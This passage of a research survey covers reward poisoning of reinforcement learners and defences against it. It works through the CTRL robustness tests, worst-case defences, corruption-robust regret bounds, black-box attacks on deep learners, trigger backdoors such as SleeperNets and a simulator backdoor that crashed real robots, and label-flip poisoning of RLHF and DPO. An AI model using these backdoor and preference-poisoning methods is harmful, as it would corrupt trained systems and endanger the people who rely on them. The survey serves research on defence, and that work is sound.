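| Mountain-Car, a car that must build up speed to climb a hill | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum at 90 degrees instead of upright | 97% | 93% |

On FrozenLake, a small grid world, the figures were 98% and 93%. The test predicted the outcome well, though between 7% and 12% of the attacks on versions classed as robust still succeeded.

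The researchers also tested whether the attack's total cost grew more slowly than time, by fitting a straight line to the total early in the run and checking whether the later total stayed below it. By this measure, the prediction was right for all versions classed as vulnerable and for 92% to 95% of those classed as robust on the three control tasks. The check is weak, however, because an attack whose cost per episode fell slightly and then stayed constant would pass, even though its total cost would keep growing in proportion to time.

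The researchers caution that their theorem gives no guarantee about the original task, which is often not linear. Their own experiment strongly supports this caution, because Half-Cheetah appears in both the robust and the vulnerable class with the same kind of target. The task itself can't be both robust and vulnerable to an attacker who wants the cheetah to run backwards. The classification describes the features that one run of CTRL produced, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the test predicts attack success "in the original environments". A designer could use the test to choose between sets of features, but the result would apply only while the learner kept using the chosen set.

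Some attacks may also have failed because the learner had poor features. The researchers stopped CTRL's training early and tuned its settings by hand to get enough versions of each class. Poor features could make the attacker's behaviour hard to learn even if the environment truly rewarded it. Training the same learner in an environment that does reward this behaviour would show whether poor features were the problem.

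A further test on artificial linear environments shows how accurate the attacker's or designer's information has to be. The researchers added random errors to the reward weights and checked whether ε* kept its sign. With errors of standard deviation 0.2, the sign stayed the same in at least 98% of environments where ε* was above 0.1 or below −0.1, but in only 60% of those where it was closer to zero. Errors in the transitions never changed the sign. Even small errors in the features often changed it, and CTRL has to estimate the features in the control tasks.

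## What can the learner do to limit the damage?

If an environment's structure does not make it resistant to poisoning, the learner has to protect itself. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies an offline learner that is given the correct transitions of its environment but possibly false rewards. Without a defence, the learner would adopt the attacker's target policy.

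The defence takes advantage of the attacker's wish to keep changes small. It assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change that gives the target policy its margin ε, measured as the straight-line distance between the true and poisoned rewards (p = 2). Only certain true rewards would have led such an attacker to the poisoned rewards R̂ that the learner sees. The learner picks the policy that does best in the worst of these cases:

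maximise, over policies π, the lowest ρ(π) over all rewards R with Attack(R, target policy, ε) = R̂

Here ρ(π) is the score of policy π under R, and Attack(R, target policy, ε) is the poisoned rewards the attacker would produce from R. The learner can identify the target policy because it is the best policy under R̂.

### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

The smallest successful change leaves some of the target policy's neighbours exactly ε behind it, and only these neighbours affect the size and direction of the change. For each of them, the attacker raises the rewards of actions that the target policy takes more often than the neighbour does, and lowers the rewards of actions it takes less often. The true rewards must therefore have the form

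R = R̂ + Σ αₙ × (ψₙ − ψ_target)

where ψ lists the share of steps that a policy spends on each action in each state. The sum runs over the neighbours that trail by exactly ε, and each αₙ is an unknown amount that is zero or positive.

The learner knows the directions of the changes but not their size. If undoing the attack in one of these directions would lower a policy's score, the policy's true score could be arbitrarily low, because αₙ has no upper limit. The learner therefore considers only policies whose scores would not fall in any of the directions, and picks the one with the highest score under R̂. It can find this policy quickly with a linear program. The policy's true score is at least as high as its score under R̂, so the learner has a guaranteed minimum without seeing a true reward.

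In the example with a rich and a poor state, the smallest attack with a margin of 0.1 changes the rewards as follows:

| | Stay when poor | Move when poor | Stay when rich | Move when rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Poisoned reward | 0.55 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 1.06 |

Under the poisoned rewards, the target policy averages 0.6 per step and both neighbours average 0.5. The defence is to choose between staying and moving at random, with equal probability, in both states. This policy spends a quarter of its steps on each of the four actions, so the increases and decreases cancel out, whatever their size. It averages 0.5 under the true rewards as well as the poisoned ones, compared with 0.1 for the target policy and 0.9 for the best policy. (The paper uses discounted reward, but the same calculation works for average reward.)

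A learner with some prior knowledge could do better. If it knew that the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, it could recover them exactly in this example and follow the best policy, because only one choice of the two unknown amounts puts all four rewards back in that range. Banihashem and colleagues leave the use of such knowledge to future work.

Banihashem and colleagues illustrate their defence on the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues used, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of 0.1. The target policy's true score is −0.42, the defence policy's is 0.03, and the best policy's is 0.34. The defence policy follows the target policy in three states and departs from it 94% of the time in the fourth.

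The researchers also limit how far the defence policy can fall short of the best one. Let a policy's loss be the best policy's true score minus its own, and let g be the amount by which the defence policy trails the target policy under the poisoned rewards. Then

loss of the defence policy ≤ the larger of g and ζ/(1 + ζ) × (loss of the target policy + ε) + g − ε,

where ζ depends on how often the various policies take each action. If the choice of action has no effect on which states the learner visits, the factor ζ/(1 + ζ) can be replaced by one half. In the two-state example it is 0.55, so the loss is at most 0.49. The actual loss is 0.4, half that of the target policy.

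This limit holds only if undoing the attack in any of the directions helps the defence policy at least as much as it helps the target policy. Otherwise, some plausible true rewards make the defence policy arbitrarily worse than the target policy, and the learner would have done better to follow the target policy. This can happen because the defence protects the learner's worst-case score, not its score relative to the target policy.

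### Suspecting an attack without knowing the margin

A real learner is unlikely to know the attacker's margin. Banihashem and colleagues have it assume an upper limit on the margin, ε_D, and compute the smallest lead that the apparently best policy has over any neighbour. If this lead is at most ε_D, the learner takes it to be the attacker's margin and applies the defence. Otherwise, it treats its rewards as unpoisoned.

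When the rewards are poisoned and ε_D is high enough, the smallest lead equals the attacker's margin, so the learner does as well as it would if it knew the margin in advance. If ε_D is too low, the learner adopts the target policy and the defence has no effect. An attacker who knows ε_D can therefore defeat the defence by choosing a larger margin, though this requires larger changes to the rewards.

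Setting ε_D very high closes that loophole but also makes the learner treat genuine rewards as possibly poisoned. If the poisoned rewards in the table were genuine, a learner using the defence would act at random and average 0.5, when it could have averaged 0.6. The learner can't tell from the rewards alone whether they have been poisoned.

The attacker can also weaken the defence by making slightly larger changes than it needs to. Suppose it gives the target policy a lead of 0.10 over always moving, as before, but 0.11 over always staying. Only one neighbour now trails by the smallest margin, so the learner undoes only half of the attack. It always moves when rich and stays about half the time when poor, which lowers its true average from 0.50 to 0.35. That is still well above the target policy's 0.1, but the tiny extra change has removed more than a third of the defence's benefit.

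Random errors have a similar effect. Banihashem and colleagues tested their defence on the nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid world, where it clearly improved on the target policy whenever ε_D was at least the attacker's margin. Noise added to the rewards after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, because it hid some of the neighbours the learner needed to identify. Accepting leads within 0.1 of the smallest one, instead of within 0.0001, made the defence more robust to noise but less effective when there was none.

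Choosing ε_D is thus a game between the attacker and the learner, which the researchers do not solve. Nika and colleagues studied online defence against adaptive attackers in 2023.

### Learners that tolerate some tampering

An online learner can be robust without guessing the attacker's method if the total amount of tampering with rewards and transitions, C, is limited. Its regret, measured in the true environment, should be low when C is zero and rise gradually as C grows.

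Such learners also limit how little corruption a successful attack can use. Rangi and colleagues use this to argue that no attack can succeed with corruption of lower order than their combined attack, which changes rewards and replaces actions. Suppose a learner's regret is at most √T + C², ignoring constants and logarithms. If the corruption C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and so does the regret. But a learner that followed an inferior target policy in nearly every episode would have regret proportional to T, so the attack must have failed.

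In Rangi and colleagues' two-state example, the target policy earns 0.5 from state 1 and the best policy earns 2. If every episode starts in state 1, a learner forced to follow the target policy loses about 1.5 million in total reward over a million episodes. If the bound's constants are 1, C would have to be at least about 1,200 for that loss to fit within the bound, and at least about 12,000 for the corresponding loss over a hundred million episodes.

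This limit applies to attacks that must work against every learner with regret of order √T. It is consistent with the bandit attacks that change rewards by a total of only about log T, because those attacks targeted learners whose regret grew like log T.

Rangi and colleagues mistakenly attribute the bound to an algorithm called BARBAR-RL. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) proves it for another of its algorithms, BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL. The paper's guarantee for BARBAR-RL covers only attackers who fix their changes to an episode before they see which policy the learner will use, whereas Rangi and colleagues' attacker sees each action before making changes. Their argument still works if BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL replaces BARBAR-RL.

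The two algorithms differ because of what the attacker sees. BARBAR-RL chooses policies at random, favouring those that look good. If it plays a policy in 1% of episodes, only about 1% of the tampering affects that policy, since the attacker can't tell when it will come up. It never discards a policy for good, so estimates that the attacker spoiled early can recover later.

An attacker who sees which policy the learner has chosen can wait for the episodes that matter, so randomness no longer helps. BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL permanently discards policies that look inferior, but it first allows for the error that a total corruption of about √T could cause. The best policy therefore survives as long as the total corruption C stays below roughly √T. Once C exceeds √T, the C² term in the regret bound exceeds T, and the bound gives no protection.

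Neither algorithm is practical, because both have to evaluate too many policies, about 10^30 for a problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps. This does not weaken the argument about attack costs, which requires only that one such learner exist.

### Can regret grow only in proportion to C?

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) improves the bound to √T + C for environments small enough to write out as a table, again without telling the learner C. Under this bound, an attacker would need total corruption proportional to T to force an inferior policy.

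Their method runs several copies of a robust learner, each of which assumes a different limit on C. The limits start at about √T and double from one copy to the next. In every episode, the method picks a copy at random, choosing the one with the lowest limit about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, the next an eighth, and so on. Copies that allow for more tampering learn more slowly, but they act less often, so they are exposed to only a small part of the tampering. If the copy with the lowest limit earns clearly less than a more cautious one, the attacker must have exceeded that limit, and the method drops the copy.

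This result seems to contradict the combined attack. Suppose a learner's regret is √T without interference, and every episode of Rangi and colleagues' example starts in state 1. Over a million episodes of the combined attack, the learner deviates from the target policy at most 4,000 times, and the attack's cost C is at most 5,000. A bound of √T + C would limit the learner's true regret to 6,000, but its true regret is about 1.5 million because it follows the target policy in nearly every episode.

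The way Wei and colleagues count corruption explains this. Their attacker fixes the changes for each episode based on what happened in earlier ones, and C includes the largest change to any action in any state, even if the learner never takes that action. The combined attack would show a reward of 0 for switching in every episode, which adds at least 1 to C per episode, or at least a million in total. The bound therefore no longer rules out the learner's loss.

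*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) explains that an attacker who reacts to the learner's action is equivalent to one who decides beforehand what to do about every possible action, except that only the change for the action taken is counted. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a bandit model in which the attacker sets the false rewards for all arms before the pull, and C counts the largest change to any arm in each round. The attacks in earlier sections require little total change because most of what the attacker plans applies only to actions the learner rarely takes. A bound like Wei and colleagues' counts the planned changes in full, including those the attacker never carries out.

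| Learner | When the attacker fixes its changes | Does the learner know C? | Regret, ignoring other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARBAR-RL, by Chen and colleagues | Before seeing the policy | No | √T + (1 + Cₚ)(Cₚ + Cᵣ) |
| BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL, by Chen and colleagues | After seeing the action | No | √T + C² |
| Copies with different limits, by Wei and colleagues | Before the episode | No | √T + C |

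Cₚ and Cᵣ are the total changes to transitions and rewards. If the attacker changes only rewards, BARBAR-RL's bound also grows in proportion to C. The squared term seems to come from the algorithm, because Wei and colleagues' later bound has no squared term for either kind of poisoning. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that transition poisoning does much more harm than reward poisoning.

Because of the combined attack, no learner can have regret of √T + C against an attacker who sees the action, if C counts only the changes actually made and the learner is not given C. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) proves a similar result for a seller who has to learn what price buyers will accept. If the seller's algorithm is not given C, some attack with C equal to twice the algorithm's normal regret makes the seller lose an amount proportional to T.

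A learner that knows C, however, can prepare for that much tampering by exploring more. The extra exploration makes it deviate from the target policy more often, and the attacker has to punish each deviation, so the attacker's budget can run out before the learner adopts that policy. The extra exploration also gives the learner regret of order C even if nobody attacks.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) applies this approach to bandits whose arms share features. It assumes that the learner knows C and that the attacker sees both the action and the true reward before choosing its change. Such an attacker can wait until the learner tries an action it rarely picks, when a single reward has a large effect on the learner's estimates. The paper also lets the true rewards vary from round to round.

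The attacker gains more from seeing the learner's action when there are many features. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* lists lower bounds on regret in which the corruption term is √d × C if the attacker chooses before seeing the action and d × C if it chooses afterward, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, these terms are 10C and 100C.

Even a learner that knows C can't avoid a loss proportional to it. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) shows that, for long enough runs, any learner has expected regret of at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64 in some environment. With ten steps (H) and ten dimensions (d), that is about 1.1C. If C is unknown, the learner in the paper chooses a tolerance, and the guarantee holds as long as the actual corruption stays within it.

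Wei and colleagues show that, for learners that use features, straightforward extensions of standard methods, including LSVI-UCB, can have regret of order √(CT) over T episodes when at most C are corrupted. With C = 100 and a million episodes, √(CT) is 10,000. Wei and colleagues reduce the order to √T + C, or 1,100 in this example, in linear Markov decision processes, but only with an algorithm that takes too long to run.

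Rewards outside the normal range are the easiest to handle. Wei and colleagues note that the learner can move any such reward to the nearest value within the range, which limits the attacker to bounded rewards.

### Checking rewards and splitting the data

A learner that can trust some of its rewards doesn't have to limit C. For example, a shop might phone a few customers to confirm their ratings. Rangi and colleagues studied this kind of limited checking for bandits in a separate 2022 paper.

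A few checks can be enough to find the better arm. Suppose two arms give rewards between 0 and 1 and their averages differ by 0.1. The learner checks 1,400 rewards from each arm and picks the arm with the higher checked average. It ignores every unchecked reward, so an attacker who falsifies those cannot affect the choice. The chance of picking the wrong arm is less than one in a million, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. In a million rounds, the learner makes only 2,800 checks, and about 3,700 would reduce the chance of error to one in a hundred million.

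The drawbacks are that the learner needs a source the attacker can't reach and throws away most of its data. If there are several states, the learner also has to know that the transitions are genuine. Checking rewards helps against an attacker who replaces actions only if the learner can also check which action produced each reward.

For a stored batch of data, the learner can instead try to certify that a small number of false records would not have changed its decision. COPA, a method from 2022, provides such certificates for offline reinforcement learning. One way to obtain a certificate is to split the data into separate parts, train a policy on each and let the policies vote. Suppose there are 50 parts, and in some state 35 policies vote to go left and 15 to go right. Each false record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker would have to change at least ten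 votes to produce a tie, so nine false records cannot change the decision, however extreme they are.

This protects against attacks that concentrate on a few records, such as Ma and colleagues' attack that changed a single reward in a grid world. It doesn't protect against their attacks that spread small changes over many records, because these can affect every part. Each policy also learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which may leave out some actions. The vote covers only one decision in one state, so to certify the total reward, the learner has to account for the states it might reach if some of its later decisions changed.

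### Training a learner against attackers

The defences above are hand-designed rules. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) instead trains a neural network to be robust. It starts from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of recent actions and rewards. On a new task, DPT's weights stay fixed and it learns only by adding to this record. An attacker can therefore poison its learning after training by falsifying the rewards in the record.

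In the adversarial version, AT-DPT, the researchers train the network and a set of attackers at the same time, with one attacker for each of 200 tasks. The attackers learn to lower the network's true reward, without aiming for a particular policy. The network learns to predict the truly best action from the poisoned record. The attacker observes the action and the true reward before making its change. The network is given no information about whether anyone is tampering, but it was trained on similar attacks.

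The main test used bandits with five arms, whose average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The attacker could alter each reward with probability 0.4. It chose a fixed change for each arm, with a penalty if the vector of changes had a length above 3. Total corruption therefore grew in proportion to the number of steps, far more than the bounds in the previous sections can handle. But about six in ten rewards were unaltered, which gives a learner enough information if it has prior knowledge of what attacks look like. The table gives the average regret over 500 steps.

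| Learner | Attack trained on this learner | Attack trained on AT-DPT | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT without adversarial training | 59.4 | 63.6 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method | 94.3 | 106.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 104.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB that ignores extreme rewards | 82.5 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

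AT-DPT did much better than the other learners against trained attackers, and slightly worse than ordinary DPT without an attack. However, the trained attackers were not as strong as they could have been. A random attack hurt AT-DPT more than the attack trained against it, and Thompson sampling and UCB each did worse against the attack trained against AT-DPT than against the one trained against itself.

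When the attacker was a second transformer that could adapt to the learner's past behaviour, AT-DPT's regret rose to 88.1, about the same as Thompson sampling's. Training against adaptive attackers brought it down to 37.1. But this version had a regret of 38.0 against simpler attackers and 21.3 with no attack, compared with 22.8 and 13.8 for the version trained on the simpler attackers. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe the loss against simpler attackers as quite small, but regret was two thirds higher, so a designer has to decide in advance which attackers to prepare for.

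Training also requires clean practice tasks with known best actions. When the researchers replaced 30% of these with the second-best action, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. They do not prove that training reaches a point where neither the attacker nor the learner can improve, so AT-DPT has no guarantee against attacks it was not trained on.

AT-DPT's advantage was smaller in an environment with several states. In a 5-by-5 grid with one goal worth 1 and another worth 2, AT-DPT earned 242 per episode against attackers trained on it, while ordinary DPT earned 144 against its own attackers. Natural policy gradient, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps, earned 229 against its own attackers, but it needed 100 episodes of practice in each new grid, whereas AT-DPT adapted within one episode. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and ordinary DPT earned 307, so training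 for robustness reduced the reward by about 13%.

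## Do the results hold for deep networks and for models trained on human preferences?

Nearly all the theory so far concerns learners that keep a table or fit a linear formula. A deep learner uses a neural network, and its states may be camera images or the joint angles and speeds of a robot. These states can't be put in a finite list, so an attacker can't calculate a separate penalty for every action in every state. That calculation also requires the exact transitions, which nobody can write down for a walking robot. The online proofs also rely on a regret guarantee, which the deep algorithms in common use lack for tasks like these. Fitting linear features to a task, as in the control tests described earlier, satisfies the assumptions only approximately.

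Part of the argument still applies to deep networks, because any learner that finds the best policy in a fixed poisoned environment will adopt the target policy if that policy is the best one there. Only experiments can show how reliably deep learners do so and how large the attacker's changes must be.

### Steering a deep learner without knowing the task

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked several deep learners without using knowledge of the learners' algorithms or the environment's dynamics. They changed the rewards in only a small fraction of training steps, and the learners ended up with poor policies. Causing a learner to perform poorly is easier than forcing it to adopt a specific policy, because any poor policy counts as success.

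*Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025) describes how an attacker with equally little knowledge can try to make the learner adopt a specific target policy. An earlier version, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023), evaluates an attack by the total change to the rewards, the largest single change, and the average distance between the learner's actions and the target actions during training. If the learner chooses from a short list of actions, this average is the share of actions that differ from the target. If actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the distance is the straight-line distance between the two actions, divided by the largest distance possible.

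The attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and lowers the reward for each other action in proportion to its distance from the target action. This is a non-target-only attack with a single penalty scale for the whole environment. The attacker has to guess the scale because it doesn't know enough to calculate the required penalties.

In place of a regret guarantee, Xu and Singh assume that efficient learners do well in some set of environments. In these, with probability at least 1 − p, the learner's average distance from the best actions is at most δ over a run of T steps. If the poisoned environment belongs to this set and the target policy is the best one in it, then

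average distance from the target actions ≤ δ + p

total change ≤ (δ + p) × T × largest single change.

These bounds follow easily from the assumption. The researchers also assume that the poisoned environment belongs to the set, which is harder to establish, so the evidence that the attack works is experimental.

The main tests used Mountain-Car and Half-Cheetah. The researchers also tried the attack on Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Walker2d (a two-legged robot). The target policies were either random or "expert" policies, produced by training a learner on the real task. An attacker might choose an expert policy because it has a habit that the learner's owner would not want.

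| Task | Target policy | Largest change to a reward | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot | Expert | 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole | Random | 5 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| CartPole | Expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper | Random | 20 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper | Expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
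| Walker2d | Random | 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d | Expert | 30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

The attack always brought the learner closer to the target, but the learner did not always end up near it. In Walker2d, two actions picked at random differ by about 0.4 on this scale, so a distance of 0.30 is only a modest improvement on chance. Random policies were easier to teach than expert ones in all four tasks, possibly because a randomly generated policy varies little from state to state, so it is easy to copy. The experiments don't test this explanation.

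The required budgets seem large compared with the tasks' own rewards, although Xu and Singh call them limited. CartPole normally gives 1 per step, and the attacker subtracts up to 5. The expert policies for Hopper and Walker2d earn 3,562 and 4,622 per episode, or about 3.6 and 4.6 per step if an episode lasts the standard 1,000 steps. The attacker's largest changes are about six times these per-step rewards. In Walker2d with an expert target, even the average change is about twice what the expert earns per step. A learner that rejected rewards outside the normal range would block much of this attack.

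The experiments also limited the attacker's total budget. In Mountain-Car, the attacker could change each reward by at most 3, and by at most 0.3 per step on average over 240,000 steps. An attack that also raises the rewards for target actions changes every reward, so it uses up this budget in the first 24,000 steps, and the learner then corrects itself. The non-target-only attack brought the learner close to the target quickly and kept it there for a long time. Once the budget ran out, the learner drifted back slowly, because it rarely tried the actions whose rewards the attacker had falsified.

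*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes an attack on learners that train on stored data. The attacker changes the recorded rewards so that bad policies look good and good policies look bad. Xu, Gumaste and Singh report that this works against current deep offline algorithms when both the change to each record and the total change are limited. Here too, the attacker wants the learner to perform poorly rather than to adopt a specific policy.

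### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A backdoor attacker wants the learner to perform its task normally until it sees a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then take an action the attacker has chosen. Testing the trained learner on that task without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor. In the terms used earlier, the attacker adds a triggered copy of every state to the environment. The target policy takes the chosen action in the copies and the truly best action in the original states.

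In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) studied what rewards such an attack needs. Earlier attackers gave the learner a fixed reward for obeying the trigger and an equally large penalty for ignoring it. The researchers built two small environments where this fails, however large the fixed amount is. In one, the return from ignoring the trigger grows with the fixed reward and exceeds the return from obeying whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. In the other, the learner earns extra reward in triggered states and comes to prefer a slow route to a fast one, so its normal behaviour suffers. A similar mistake in the reward taught the simulated bicycle to ride in circles.

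Their own attack varies the false rewards with the situation, to cancel the effect of what happens after the trigger and to protect normal behaviour. They prove that a policy is then optimal only if it obeys every trigger and is optimal for the original task. As with the other attacks on deep learners, there is no proof that a neural network will find such a policy.

In six tasks, including simulated driving, bitcoin trading and two Atari games, learners trained under the new attack took the attacker's chosen action 100% of the time when the trigger appeared, and kept at least 96.5% of their normal performance. The attack altered fewer than 0.05% of training steps, and about six per million in the trading task. TrojDRL, which uses fixed rewards, succeeded 57% to 99.8% of the time, and in a car-racing task it left the learner with 27% of its normal performance. TrojDRL did best on the Atari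 games, which had been the usual test for such attacks, so the weakness of fixed rewards was easy to miss.

These comparisons used a version of TrojDRL that could not replace the learner's actions, so they don't show how the strongest earlier attacks would have performed. They also don't isolate the benefit of varying the rewards. In a highway-merging task, the new attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the correction for later rewards switched off. Some of its advantage probably comes from seeing whole episodes before choosing which steps to alter.

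The attacker needs access to the machine that trains the learner, and the false rewards can grow without limit. Rathbun and colleagues note that a victim who looks for unusual rewards may detect the attack.

### A backdoor that leaves rewards alone

Many simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the victim's own code computes the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the developer of such a simulator can still install a backdoor.

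The Daze attack is a form of action manipulation. It leaves the simulated physics intact but sometimes executes different actions from those the learner chose. If, during training, the learner does not respond to a trigger as the attacker wants, the simulator executes random actions for several steps. Otherwise, the learner keeps control.

Liu and Lai's attacker had to find out which actions were bad enough to punish deviations, and it could not teach the learner the worst available action. The developer doesn't need to know the rewards, because random behaviour does badly in almost any useful task. The developer can also teach an action that would be disastrous in real use, because obeying has no consequences during training. Rathbun and colleagues prove that if random actions are never part of a best policy, every optimal policy in the poisoned simulator obeys the trigger and also solves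 the original task. The condition excludes environments where all behaviour earns the same reward. Transition attacks in small environments also failed in that case.

| Task | Obeyed the trigger | Normal performance, poisoned | Normal performance, not poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher, a robot arm | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
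| Wheeled robot crossing an intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Robot waiter | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

These figures are averages over five training runs in simulation. In the first three tasks, the trigger appeared in 1% of steps. In four Atari games, with triggers in 0.3% of steps, the learners responded to the trigger with the attacker's chosen action 97.6% to 99.9% of the time. Normal performance fell by 11% for the robot waiter and 6% for Half-Cheetah, but both drops were within the variation between runs.

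Reward-based attacks did much worse on the first three tasks. The SleeperNets attack never exceeded 7.5%, even though its attacker could read and alter the rewards. This doesn't mean reward poisoning is inherently weaker, because the original attack was designed for short lists of actions, and the researchers' own adaptation to continuous actions may not have been the best one.

The researchers then ran the trained policies on real robots. When the trigger appeared, the wheeled robot accelerated into another robot, and the waiter robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying. The researchers know of no earlier demonstrations of this kind on hardware. The tests show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulation to reality, but not how often it does, since the speed measurements for the wheeled robot come from only two runs.

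Existing defences look for triggers by comparing behaviour with clean data, which the victim can't collect from a poisoned simulator. Engineers also deliberately add random disturbances to simulators to make learners more robust, and an attacker could hide the attack among them. The researchers recommend simulators whose code the victim can inspect, though they acknowledge that inspection may miss the attack.

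### When the reward comes from human comparisons

Developers of language models often have no numerical reward, so they show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one the people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner infers a reward function from these comparisons, then trains its policy to score well on it while staying close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward function and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons directly.

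Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers the first response is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses. The attacker can no longer subtract an amount from a reward. Instead, it adds false comparisons or flips the labels of existing ones, and its cost is the number of comparisons it adds or flips.

For example, suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 88 prefer the first. The learner infers that the first response's reward is higher by log(88/12), or about 2. An attacker who wants the learner to infer a higher reward for the second must flip 39 labels, which makes the count 49 to 51, or add 77 new comparisons, which makes it 88 to 89. With 1,000 comparisons split in the same proportion, the attacker must flip or add about ten times as many. Each label counts as only one comparison,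 so it can't outweigh the rest the way a single false reward can when nothing limits its size.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who adds comparisons until the trained policy comes within a chosen distance of the target policy. It assumes that the attacker knows the environment fully and can find two responses whose features differ by any amount in any direction. The second assumption is strong for real text. For RLHF that ignores the reference policy, the proof reuses Rakhsha and colleagues' result that the target policy needs to beat only its neighbours.

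In that case, the limits on the number of added comparisons depend on the number of states and actions, the required accuracy, and the size and variety of the clean data. When the learner has to stay near a reference policy, the limits depend on how strictly it must do so and how far the target is from the reference, rather than on the number of states and actions. The analysis suggests that, for distant targets, DPO stays closer to the reference policy under attack than RLHF does. According to a later paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the number of added comparisons an attacker needs in this analysis grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, as in the example above.

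### How many labels must the attacker flip?

Yang and colleagues study flipped labels in a simple form of DPO, where the policy's preferences are linear in a set of features. Training stops where the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss changes as the policy's weights change, is zero. Flipping a label shifts this gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current policy is. The attacker therefore has to find a set of labels whose shifts add up to exactly what the target policy needs. If g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, then

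number of flips ≥ (length of g − tolerance) / 2β,

where β is a setting of DPO that scales the effect of each comparison, and the tolerance is the error in the gradient that the attacker accepts. If g has a length of 100, β is 0.1 and the tolerance is zero, the attacker must flip at least 500 labels.

The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar data roughly doubles g and the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues also claim that a smaller β protects the learner, but only for a fixed g. Each comparison's contribution to g shrinks as β does, so the protection may be small in practice.

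An attacker who can only flip labels may be unable to reach the target at all, unlike one who can set every reward. If no comparison in the data pairs a French response with an English one, flipping labels can't teach this learner to prefer French. Deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard in general.

The paper also gives a condition that rules out every attack with at most K flips:

length of g − tolerance > b × √(K + κK(K − 1)).

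Here b is the length of the largest shift from one flip, and κ measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 100 flips, the right side is 10b if κ is 0, about 33b if κ is 0.1, and 100b if κ is 1. Varied comparisons make the learner harder to attack because the flips do not all push in the same direction. A dataset that fails this test may still be safe.

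The researchers tested their search methods on small subsets of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test, they flipped seven of 50 labels, took the resulting policy as the target, and had two algorithms look for the flips. Both found all seven, one of them in about 0.0001 seconds. The attacked policy was 0.224 away from the clean one, on a scale where the maximum is 2, and only about 0.012 from the target. The test shows that an attacker can quickly find which labels to flip when a few flips are enough. Because the researchers created the target by flipping labels, it doesn't show that a few flips would be enough to produce a policy an attacker would actually want.

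*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, published in October 2026, addresses the defender's side.

This 2026 paper notes that few defences for offline training deal with attacks designed to produce a specific policy, and it proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flipped labels. Ordinary labelling mistakes differ from these attacks because they don't all favour the same policy.

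### What researchers have tried on language models

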